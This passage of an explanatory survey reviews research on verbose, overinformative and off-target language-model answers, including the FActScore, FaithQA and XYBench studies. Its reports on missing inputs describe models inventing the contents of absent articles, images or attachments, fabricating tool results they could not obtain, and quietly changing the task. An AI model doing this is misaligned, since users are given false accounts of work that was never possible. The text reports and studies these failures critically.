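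The probabilities of the first token suggest how this happens. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one. When asked for the sample size in a user study, Llama 3 8B assigned 98 percent to "34", the start of the correct figure of 34,432, and answered "34,432 users". When asked for the average length of the sentences in a dataset, it assigned 48 percent to "Average", 29 percent to a quotation mark and only 18 percent to "15", the start of the correct figure of 15.5. It answered "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". When no answer stands out, a safe opening word can be the most probable token, and the model then has to continue because "Average" is not an answer by itself.

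When the right answer was missing from the start of a response, the extra words seldom supplied it. When the researchers cut Llama 3 8B's wordy answers on Qasper to their first four tokens, recall fell only from 44.9 to 43.1 percent.

### Passing wordy answers to a stronger model

If wordiness signals doubt, a system can use it to decide when to ask for help. Zhang and colleagues built a cascade that works as follows:

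1. Arrange the models from weakest to strongest, and put the question to the weakest.
2. If the answer is concise, return it and stop.
3. If the answer is wordy, discard it and put the question to the next model.
4. Return the last model's answer, whatever its length.

On Qasper, Mistral 7B alone was wordy in 63.8 percent of its answers and GPT-4o in 31.8 percent. A cascade from Mistral to GPT-4o was wordy in 16.6 percent. (The abstract gives 16.16 percent, which is the average over all five datasets.) The cascade is wordy less often than even the stronger model because its final answer is wordy only when both models are. It can also save time. On NarrativeQA it took 5.9 seconds per question, compared with 14.9 for GPT-4o alone, because Mistral answered many questions without GPT-4o.

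The cascade checks only length, so it accepts a wrong answer that is three words long. It also depends on knowing in advance that three words are enough, and these questions were designed that way. An assistant that receives both "Who wrote 1984?" and "Why did Orwell write 1984?" would first have to determine which one needs a short answer.

### Hard questions as a common cause

A hard question could cause both the extra words and the error, in which case a shorter answer would be just as wrong. The recall gap therefore doesn't prove that extra words make answers worse. The link with uncertainty fits the hard-question explanation well, but that explanation cannot account for the excess in YapBench, where the factual questions are easy and models add paragraphs to correct answers. Borisov and colleagues attribute that excess mainly to length bias in training.

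The cascade results give a rough check on how much wordiness depends on the question. Two models would be wordy on mostly the same questions if the questions alone determined wordiness. If the questions had no influence, both models would be wordy about as often as the product of their separate rates. For Mistral and GPT-4o, that product averages 15.1 percent over the five sets, and the cascade's actual rate was 16.2 percent. The figures are 7.3 and 10.8 percent for a Llama and Claude pair, and 7.5 and 11.6 percent for a Gemma and Gemini pair. So some questions draw wordy answers from both models, but much of the wordiness is specific to one model. Difficulty could still be the cause, because a question that is hard for a weak model may be easy for a strong one.

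In mathematics, the length of a model's answer can closely follow the difficulty of the problem. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong answers to one set of problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000, but the data don't show whether difficulty made the answers longer or length caused the errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length separated right from wrong answers well on competition mathematics, where harder problems need longer solutions. In all eight models tested, length was a weaker signal on other kinds of task, as one would expect if it mostly reflects difficulty.

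*ShorterBetter* (2025) used two small reasoning models to generate ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were more than 5,500 tokens longer on average. Comparing answers to the same problem rules out differences in difficulty between problems as the explanation. It's still unclear whether the extra length causes the errors, since a model that has made a mistake may go on longer while it tries to recover. The token counts also include reasoning text, most of which a user may never see.

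The most direct test is to limit the length of models' answers and see whether they improve. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 benchmark questions and selected the 115 on which small models beat large ones. Hakim then repeated these questions with a word limit, for example 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points, and the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1. On questions about a given passage, the limit did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

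This is better evidence that length itself can do harm, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates the effect. Hakim selected questions on which the large models had done badly with the ordinary prompt, so almost any change of prompt might have raised their scores. The experiment doesn't show how a word limit would affect scores on the other 1,370 questions, where large models had no such disadvantage.

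With newer models, there is less reason to take a long answer as a sign of error. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions and found no meaningful link between the wordiness of a response and its correctness. Multiple-choice questions give a model fewer ways to hedge than open questions do, so the link may persist on open questions.

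## Does added information make an answer less accurate or less useful?

An added claim can help the person who asked, make no difference, or mislead them. Suppose someone asks when a museum opens, and the answer is "At 10." A reply might add that the museum closes on Mondays, which is useful to anyone planning a Monday visit. It might add that the museum dates from 1823, which is true but doesn't help with the visit. Or it might say that entry is free when it costs £15, which is worse than adding nothing because the visitor may rely on it. Fact-checking will catch the false addition, but judging which of the true ones is useful requires some idea of why the person asked.

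An addition can also be false because it is out of date. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They don't count this as hallucination, because the answer matches the training data, but after the 2024 Paris games it misleads a reader just as an invented answer would.

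### The arithmetic of added claims

If each claim in a reply is true with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability that all n claims are true is pⁿ. At 95 percent accuracy per claim, a reply with ten claims has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one error, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

| Accuracy of each claim | 1 claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
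|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

Errors are only roughly independent. If a reply names the wrong film, what it says about the film's director is probably wrong too. Errors also cluster by subject. Suppose a model is always right about famous people and right 90 percent of the time about obscure ones, with errors independent within each group, and half the questions concern each group. Its average accuracy is 95 percent, but all the claims in a ten-claim reply are true about 67 percent of the time, rather than the 60 percent expected if all errors were independent. With the same average accuracy, this figure could range from 50 percent, if no reply contained more than one error, to 95 percent, if every reply were either entirely right or entirely wrong.

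All these cases average half a false claim per ten claims. Clustering changes how many replies contain an error, but each added claim still raises the expected number of errors unless it is certain to be true.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long reply usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that many later studies have built on:

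1. Split the reply into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check whether a trusted source, in their case Wikipedia, supports each one.
3. Divide the number of supported facts by the total.

A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over the replies in which it attempted an answer. The version of ChatGPT available at the time was asked for biographies of 183 people. Its replies contained about 35 facts each, and human checkers gave it a score of 58 percent. Its score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure.

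The method treats all facts as equally important. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, lists the same assumption. A reply to a precise question therefore scores 50 percent whether it consists of the right answer and a false aside or a wrong answer and a true aside. The score also ignores omissions, so a reply with a single true fact and nothing else scores 100 percent.

SAFE, a method from 2024, checks facts with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant ones, runs about five searches for each of the rest, and has a language model decide whether the results support the fact. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with human verdicts on 786 facts. SAFE agreed with people 84 percent of the time but took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per reply. FActScore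 agreed only 70 percent of the time, largely because it checked a single Wikipedia page. An actor's page may not name a film's director, but the film's own page does. The paper's own method checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for the facts that fail. It reached 89 percent agreement at $0.07 per reply.

Evaluations of this kind can reward added claims. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure of prompting for as many details and examples as possible. Its main score, F1@100, combines the share of facts that are supported with the number of supported facts, up to a target of 100. A reply with ten facts, all supported, scores 0.18, while one with 100 supported facts and 25 unsupported ones scores 0.89. This scoring may be reasonable for an encyclopedia article, but a developer who used it to tune replies to precise questions would be training the model to add unnecessary facts.

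### Are later claims less accurate?

Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start in all three systems they tested. Zhao and colleagues examined biographies written by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and found that 97.1 percent of the facts in the first sentence were supported, compared with 92.0 percent in the second and 90.8 percent in all the sentences after the first. Those later sentences contained about 60 facts per biography on average, of which five or six were unsupported.

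Asking for longer biographies also lowered accuracy, from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at 500. Accuracy fell less for descriptions of things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

They then tested three possible causes:

- **Early errors spread.** The researchers put an error into the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was as accurate as before (91.2 percent, against 90.8 without the planted error).
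- **Long text is harder to continue accurately.** GPT-4o wrote a section on the person's early life, then one of fixed length on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the accuracy of the second, which went from 92.5 to 92.3 percent.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** The researchers compared 400 words on one part of a life with 200 words on each of two parts. Splitting the space raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

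The third explanation fits best. It suggests that answers get worse when a model is asked for more than it can reliably provide, so adding a few details on a familiar subject may carry little risk.

In the same experiments, an error in one fact made an error in the next slightly more likely, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no detectable effect on later facts. This supports using the pⁿ formula, which assumes errors are independent, within a single reply. But the calculation measures each error against that reply's own average, so it cannot detect whether errors cluster by subject. The gap between famous and obscure people suggests that this clustering is much stronger than the link between neighbouring facts.

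Other studies disagree about how general the decline is. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that unsupported statements concentrate towards the end of long document summaries. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) found that in image captions, 6.7 percent of first claims about objects mentioned something that was not in the picture, compared with 19.9 percent of claims from the fourth on. The captions came from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Errors probably rose because such models rely less on the image as they write, which has no direct equivalent in a text question. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), however, found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of model answers, although its data included few very long ones.

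Later claims are also not quite the same as peripheral ones. A biography tends to open with easy facts, such as nationality and profession, but the answer to a hard, precise question may be the least certain claim in the reply. The additions may be facts that almost any model gets right, such as "Paris is a centre of art" in an answer about France. So these results show that long replies on one subject tend to get less accurate as they go on, but not that the core answer is generally more reliable than what surrounds it.

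### Preambles and unrequested advice

True additions can also waste a reader's time. In *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) put 900 questions about passwords, scams, antivirus software and similar topics to GPT-4. They collected 858 of these, mostly from the help pages of public bodies and companies, and the other 42 were paraphrases. Security specialists judged 73 percent of the replies fully accurate, 68 percent thorough, 98 percent relevant and 83 percent direct, meaning that the opening words responded to the question.

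The other 17 percent opened with something else. Asked "Can I trust Google password manager?", GPT-4 began by explaining that Google Password Manager stores passwords. The researchers call this habit "LLM-splaining", by analogy with mansplaining. The term covers generic remarks, praise for the question, and openings that tell users what their question shows they already know. The researchers noted it 260 times across GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini. That count doesn't measure how often the models do this, because Llama 3 and Gemini were checked only on questions where GPT-4 had fallen short.

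More than 58 percent of the indirect replies also had a fault in accuracy, thoroughness or relevance, compared with about 44 percent of the direct replies, a figure implied by the study's totals. The preamble may not be the cause, because how-to questions had more indirect replies than factual ones, and also more errors and omissions.

More seriously, some unrequested advice was wrong. When asked "What is spoofing?", Llama 3 also recommended strong passwords and two-factor authentication as protection, although neither stops a scammer from calling with a faked number. A reader who wanted only a definition might then feel safer than they are.

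The ratings also show that cutting every addition would be a mistake. Nearly a third of GPT-4's replies lacked something the specialists considered necessary, about twice as many as opened indirectly. For example, when asked what to do about a compromised master password, the models failed to say that the user should also change every password stored in the password manager.

### Guessing at goals the user doesn't have

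A model has to infer what the user is trying to do before it can choose a useful addition, and it can infer too much. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* with planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or scheduling deliveries. In each puzzle, a simulated person had several goals but had told a robot only some of them. A language model was given the stated goals, the person's plan and two descriptions of the starting situation, and had to list all of the person's goals.

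With the better of two prompts, Gemma 4 26B listed goals that the person didn't have in 17 percent of its answers on average, and Qwen3.5 27B did so in 11 percent. The researchers then let the models ask questions, which another language model answered in the person's place. With otherwise the same prompt, the shares rose to 33 percent for Gemma and 36 percent for Qwen. Mistral Small 24B, which they report only for the block puzzles, went from 82 to 88 percent. Asking questions did help in some cases, such as the block puzzles, where Gemma's share of fully correct answers rose from 13 to 42 percent. But the model that answered the questions sometimes gave false information, which may explain some of the extra goals.

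This study is indirect evidence about added claims, because the models had to list goals in a formal notation, and an assistant answering a precise question doesn't normally list the user's goals. The models were also small by current standards. But they often filled gaps in a user's stated purpose with invented goals, which would lead an assistant to add information the user has no use for.

### How people choose what to add

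People also give information they weren't asked for, and often should. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) asked participants to imagine working in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A plain "no" is true and answers the question, but most people offered an alternative. This first experiment used 30 such scenes and about 160 participants. In 52 percent of replies, people named only the best alternative (here, the iced coffee). In another 18 percent, they named a similar option such as the soda, sometimes together with the best one. One in five offered no alternative, one in ten listed everything, and almost nobody suggested only the Chardonnay.

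The second experiment, with about 120 participants, kept the question and the available items the same but changed the asker's purpose. In one scene, described in Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, a friend asks for a blanket, and the available items are bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. The best offer is the sleeping bag if the friend is hosting a sleepover, but the bubble wrap if the friend needs to pack a large mirror. Participants changed their offers accordingly, so they weren't just naming whatever most resembled a blanket.

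The researchers gave the same scenes to language models, including GPT-3. The table shows selected types of reply in the second experiment. Most of the remaining replies named other combinations of items.

| Who replied | Only the best alternative | Every alternative | No alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, shown the reasoning for another scene | 28% | 39% | 0% |
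| GPT-3, shown a good reply to another scene | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3, shown both | 45% | 9% | 0% |

Without help, GPT-3 tended to list everything. A single example of a good reply nearly eliminated this, while an explanation of the reasoning worked less well. ChatGPT also tended to list everything unless it was given an example. Human participants may have listed less partly because they had to type out every item and could not copy text from the scene. These models date from 2022 and early 2023, so the figures do not describe current assistants.

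### Warnings and corrected premises

Some questions cannot be answered well without added information. If someone asks in which year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, "1921" is the right year, but that answer alone would leave in place the false belief that he won it for relativity. The prize recognised his work in theoretical physics, especially on the photoelectric effect, so even the shortest adequate answer has to include that correction.

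A similar problem arises when a user asks how to do something but has already settled on a poor method. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collects 8,115 such questions. In one, a baker asks what will thicken icing that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but the icing is sliding because the cakes are still warm. Recommending cornstarch would answer the question without solving the problem.

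Yerukola and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the models identified the user's misconception in 47 to 60 percent of replies, compared with 79 percent for human answers. On a hand-collected set of everyday questions, the models identified it in 45 to 52 percent of replies, and people again in 79 percent. The comparison favours the human answers because the researchers found the Stack Overflow questions by searching for threads where someone had already pointed out this kind of mistake, but the models still missed around half of the corrections users needed.

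Given a choice between a literal answer and a better one that addressed the underlying problem, the models chose the better one in 71 to 84 percent of the Stack Overflow cases. They were much less likely to write such an answer unprompted.

### What makes an addition helpful

*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) uses a definition of relevance from decision theory. The asker must choose among options whose value depends on their goal, and added information is relevant to the extent that it helps them choose better. The speaker weighs that benefit against the effort of saying it. The iced coffee is relevant because the customer might otherwise leave without a drink. Once the customer knows about the coffee, the soda is relevant only if they might prefer it, so a speaker who is unsure of the customer's taste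 has a reason to mention both.

The café experiments assumed that the speaker knows what is in stock. A language model may be wrong about what it adds, so its accuracy has to enter the calculation as well. Let p be the probability that an added claim is true, B its benefit to the asker if it is true, H the harm if it is false, and c the cost of reading it. The addition is worth making if

pB > (1 − p)H + c

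If the asker doesn't need a claim, its benefit B is zero, so adding it can only make the answer worse, however accurate the model is. At 90 percent accuracy, and ignoring the effort of reading it, a claim is worth adding only if its benefit when right is more than one-ninth of its harm when wrong. The advice about two-factor authentication fails this test because two-factor authentication doesn't protect against spoofed calls.

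The model seldom has full information about who is asking, so B has to be an average over the people who might plausibly send that question. This favours brief warnings about serious risks. If one user in fifty would otherwise leave stolen passwords in use, a sentence telling everyone to change them is probably worth the other 49 users' time. The warning takes the least of their time if it comes after the answer.

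## How do models misread a clear question?

A user asked GPT-4o for three European explorers who had sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. The list began with Ferdinand Magellan, even though the reply included the fact that he came from Portugal. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) calls this intent hallucination, which means answering as if the question had different constraints. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into 11 types, classifies it under "instruction inconsistency". This misreading can happen even when the question has only one sensible interpretation.

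Hao and colleagues write C(q) for the set of intent constraints in a question q, and Ĉ(q) for the set the model acts on. An intent hallucination occurs when the two sets differ. They call it an omission if Ĉ(q) lacks a constraint, as with the explorers' birthplace, and a misinterpretation if Ĉ(q) contains something the user never supplied, such as an article the user forgot to attach. Nobody can observe Ĉ(q) directly, so a grader has to infer it from the reply.

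In another version of the example, the question asks for explorers from Spain, and GPT-4o again lists Magellan. This case is less clear because Magellan sailed for Spain. The reply, which the paper presents as off-target but factually accurate, also contains a mistake, because Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521 and never completed the voyage.

GPT-4o made a similar error when asked for festivals celebrated only in England. It named Midsummer, then added that Scandinavia and the Baltic states celebrate it widely. Hao and colleagues conclude that models often detect when they are omitting something. A simpler explanation may be that a model writes its reply from left to right, so it has already given the name when it produces the fact that rules it out.

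### The Constraint Score

To measure these failures, Hao and colleagues have GPT-4o split each question into constraints and sort them into three groups. Place, time, subject and action are mandatory and have a weight of 3. Qualifiers and quantities are important and have a weight of 2. Anything else, including exclusions, is optional and has a weight of 1. GPT-4o then decides whether the reply satisfies each constraint, and the result is

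Constraint Score = 10 × satisfied weight ÷ total weight

The explorer question has four mandatory constraints (explorers, from Europe, before the 18th century, circumnavigated the globe), one important constraint (three names) and one optional constraint (not born in England or Portugal). The total weight is 4 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. A grader might reasonably call the exclusion mandatory because it also concerns a place, which would raise the total to 17. The table shows the score both ways, with a constraint counted as satisfied only if every name meets it.

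| Names in the reply | Fault | Score if the exclusion is optional | Score if it is mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elcano, van Noort, van Spilbergen | None | 10 | 10 |
| Elcano, van Noort, Drake | Drake was born in England | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Elcano, van Noort | One name is missing | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Elcano, van Noort, Bougainville | Bougainville sailed in the 1760s | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Elcano, van Noort, Magellan | Magellan was born in Portugal and did not finish | 7.3 | 6.5 |

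In the paper, a score of 9 or more counts as strong adherence. If the exclusion is treated as optional, the list with Drake meets this threshold, even though it breaks a condition the user stated. It also scores higher than a list of two correct names. The share of replies that score 10 is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on the weights.

Hao and colleagues compared the Constraint Score with human grades for 1,000 replies. Its mean squared error was 0.50, against 4.72 for an LLM judge that rated each reply from 1 to 10. However, the human graders had to follow the Constraint Score's rules, so the comparison shows that GPT-4o applies those rules much as people do, but not that the rules capture what users care about.

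### The FaithQA benchmark

FaithQA, the benchmark in the same paper, contains 20,068 problems. Omission is tested by 5,000 of them, of which 3,000 are factual questions with several conditions and 2,000 are requests for stories or poems. The other 15,068 leave out a text that the task requires. Hao and colleagues tested seven models on 150 randomly chosen problems from each category and difficulty level. The table gives the share of perfect replies for four of the models.

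| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 49% | 57% | 37% | 20% |
| Stories | 38% | 29% | 34% | 8% |
| Poems | 40% | 51% | 60% | 7% |
| Evaluating a response, one input missing | 9% | 7% | 29% | 23% |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

These models are from 2024, and the table does not reliably show which was best. Across the six tasks, GPT-4o's rate of perfect replies did not differ significantly from any other model's.

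In the response-evaluation task, the model should receive a question, someone's response to it and an article, and then judge how well the response answers the question. The researchers removed one of the three. A good reply would point out the gap and either ask for the missing text or decline. Instead, the models usually did one of two things:

- **They invented the missing text.** When GPT-4o had to explain how one article contradicted a second and agreed with a third, it made up a summary of the absent third article and built its analysis on it. Some replies did say that the invented article was hypothetical, which at least lets the user see the problem.
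- **They changed the task.** When the question was missing, GPT-4o praised the response as a clear summary of the article, although it was supposed to judge how well the response answered the question.

In the appendix's breakdown by missing item, GPT-4o correctly handled a missing response in 45 percent of cases on average, a missing article in 20 percent and a missing question in 10 percent. This makes sense if models proceed whenever part of the task is still possible. Without the question, a model can still compare the response with the article, but without the response it has nothing to evaluate.

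However, these figures average 25 percent, compared with 9 percent in the main results. For Mistral 7B, the average is 2 percent in the appendix and 23 percent in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the differences, so the exact rates for this task are unreliable, though GPT-4o's rates are low in both tables.

### Missing inputs in newer models

Hao and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later studies did, mostly with missing images instead of missing articles. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images in 20 subject categories without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent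 of the time. When asked to diagnose patients from nonexistent scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases far more often than normal findings.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from science questions and found that 28 models explicitly noted missing information in only 9.2 percent of 31,248 cases. Some of the other replies were not inventions, because the text sometimes gave enough clues to answer and the prompt asked for an answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tested models on 274 mathematical, logical and everyday problems with missing or conflicting premises. The models could ask for the missing fact, answer under a stated assumption, or abstain, but none did well on all six types of flaw.

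One reason may be that a gap contains no text for the model to process. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at detecting omitted text but did substantially better when a placeholder marked the gap. The paper suggests that attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input, has difficulty representing missing text.

At least one developer has made progress on this. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing content in 93.8 percent of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. It avoided inventing results in 84.8 percent of another 500 prompts, which required tools it didn't have, compared with 26.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These prompts differ from FaithQA's, so the figures don't measure the improvement since GPT-4o, but they suggest that language models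 don't inevitably invent missing inputs.

Reasoning also seems to help small models stick to what the user asked for. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026), ten such models turned 716 plain-language requests for computing services into formal requirements. When one request specified at least 50 GB of storage and the machine with the lowest memory use, Qwen3.5 9B added an unrequested requirement about where in the network the service should run. Without worked examples in the prompt, reasoning lowered the rate of unsupported requirements and values in all ten models. With both examples and reasoning, the rate fell to about 1 percent in the best models.

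### Do more conditions cause more misreadings?

Hao and colleagues report that the rate of perfect answers to factual questions "consistently declines" as the number of constraints grows. They classed questions with up to four constraints as easy and those with more as hard. Across seven models and three topics, the rate was lower for hard questions than for easy ones in 16 of 21 comparisons and higher in five.

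| Model and topic | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, history | 70% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, culture | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-4o, technology | 42% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B, history | 52% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B, culture | 48% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B, technology | 57% | 56% |

The other two rises, for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on technology, were one point each and could easily be chance. An 18-point rise on 150 questions per level is less likely to be chance.

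Even the falls can't be attributed to the extra conditions alone, because the researchers deliberately gave more conditions to questions about less common concepts. A model could therefore fail a hard question because it knew too little about the subject. The creative tasks are a better test of the extra conditions, because the researchers drew those conditions at random from a list of 40. With more conditions, GPT-4o's rate of perfect stories fell from 53 to 22 percent, and its rate of perfect poems fell from 44 to 35 percent. Llama 3 70B's rate of perfect poems was 51 percent at both levels.

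Some decline is inevitable, because a perfect reply must satisfy every constraint and each extra one is another chance to fail. But GPT-4o's average Constraint Score for stories also fell, from 8.4 to 7.6, which suggests it met a smaller share of the constraints when there were more of them.

Hao and colleagues also conclude that fact-checking catches fewer of the larger models' failures, but their figures, as they define them, imply the opposite. The paper's "Fact" column gives the percentage of intent-hallucinated replies that are factually accurate. On easy history questions, this was 30 percent for GPT-4o and 72 percent for the smaller GPT-4o mini. By that definition, a fact-checker could catch 70 percent of GPT-4o's failed replies but only 28 percent of GPT-4o mini's. Either the column is mislabeled or the conclusion is backwards.

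The general point still holds, because many failed replies were accurate under that definition and would pass a fact-check done without looking at the question.

### When the model knows the fact but doesn't use it

A model might list Magellan because it lacks the information about where he was born, or because it has the information but doesn't use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test to separate these causes. The researchers paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The model had to pick the right name without web access. The researchers also asked it about the deciding fact separately for each scientist.

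The table gives error rates on the 2,925 questions. The middle column covers only questions for which the model answered both separate fact questions correctly.

| Model | Reasoning | All questions | Both facts known | Profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
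| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

With low reasoning, 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors came on questions where it had learned both facts. Supplying the scientists' profiles in the prompt removed nearly all errors, so the models could compare the candidates when given the facts. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because the researchers used it to write the questions.

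Hu and colleagues explain the errors as competition between associations. They write the probability of an answer y to a prompt z as

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

where k is a cue in the prompt, t is the task that the cue suggests, and the sum runs over all pairs of cue and task. The phrase "special relativity" appears with Einstein's name in a vast number of texts. If that association gets most of the weight, the model answers "Einstein" despite the "not". The paper proves that the more common association wins under certain assumptions. But one of them is that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the failure that the theory is meant to explain. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so they could not check how often each association occurred.

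In the scientist test by Hao and colleagues, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had an error rate of 8.2 percent in those cases and 13.5 percent in the others. This result counts against a simple version of their idea that models favour famous names, as with Magellan. The test gave both names in the prompt, so fame may still matter when a model has to come up with the names itself, as in the explorer question.

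### When a strong cue outweighs a requirement

Models also miss requirements that a question implies but doesn't state. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a Mastodon user who asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the user wanted to wash the car and so needed to bring it.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" in answer to this question. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred "walk" in all six phrasings. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards "drive", while changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects.

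The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is a sensible choice. For both destinations, the models' preference for walking fell as the distance grew. The two curves had the same shape, but the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. So the models did consider the purpose of the trip, but only as one factor to weigh against the distance. A person would see that the car has to be at the car wash, which makes the distance irrelevant. Altered versions of well-known riddles can cause a similar error.

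Hu and colleagues found the same kind of failure when the prompt did state the requirement. They wrote 500 everyday questions with two options each, one tempting but wrong. In one question, the user has to document a toll error for the payroll office and needs the original receipt to get a refund from the toll agency. The payroll office scans receipts, so a copy would do, but a model advised giving it the original. Error rates were 3.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8 percent for GPT-5.2, 16.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Because the questions were designed to mislead, error rates on ordinary questions are probably much lower.

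### Which features of a question go with errors?

The wording of a question can also make errors more likely. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 questions from 13 public datasets, all answered by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They reworded each question six times and compared the six answers with the reference answer. A question was "safe" if no answer failed, "borderline" if one to three failed, and "risky" if four or more did. GPT-4o also labelled each question for features such as negation and rare words.

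In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means that questions with the feature tended to fall into a riskier class. A ratio of 2 means the odds of being in a riskier class were twice as high. The last column estimates how much the feature changes the share of risky questions after adjusting for the other features and the dataset. Watson and colleagues gave no estimate where there were too few comparable questions with and without the feature.

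| Feature of the question | Odds ratio | Adjusted change in risky share |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks specifics | 2.38 | +20 to +21 points |
| Has several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +8 to +10 points |
| Contains a negation | 1.36 | No estimate |
| Contains irrelevant details | 1.28 | No estimate |
| Refers back to something, as with "it" or "that" | 1.24 | +6 to +7 points |
| Contains rare words | 1.10 | +1 to +2 points |
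| Contains a superlative | 0.90 | −3 points |
| Has a verifiable answer | 0.33 | No estimate |

The strongest feature, a lack of specifics, applies to questions with more than one reading. Among clearly worded questions, nested clauses seem to matter most. The higher risk with negation fits the Einstein example, though the odds ratio for negation does not account for differences between datasets.

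Longer questions appeared less risky overall, despite the risk from nested clauses. This is probably because the length included any passage supplied with the question. Only 8 percent of questions with a passage were risky, compared with 45 percent of those with neither a passage nor answer options. Among questions with neither, the risk rose with length.

Watson and colleagues call every failed answer a hallucination, but their measure only detects a mismatch with the reference answer. It can't distinguish made-up facts from correct answers to a different reading of the question, and those correct answers may account for part of the effect of missing specifics. The labels are also imperfect. The instructions for detecting words with several meanings used "What is the weather like in Java?" as an example of an ambiguous question because Java is also a programming language. Because the study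 is observational, it doesn't show that rewriting a question would prevent the error.

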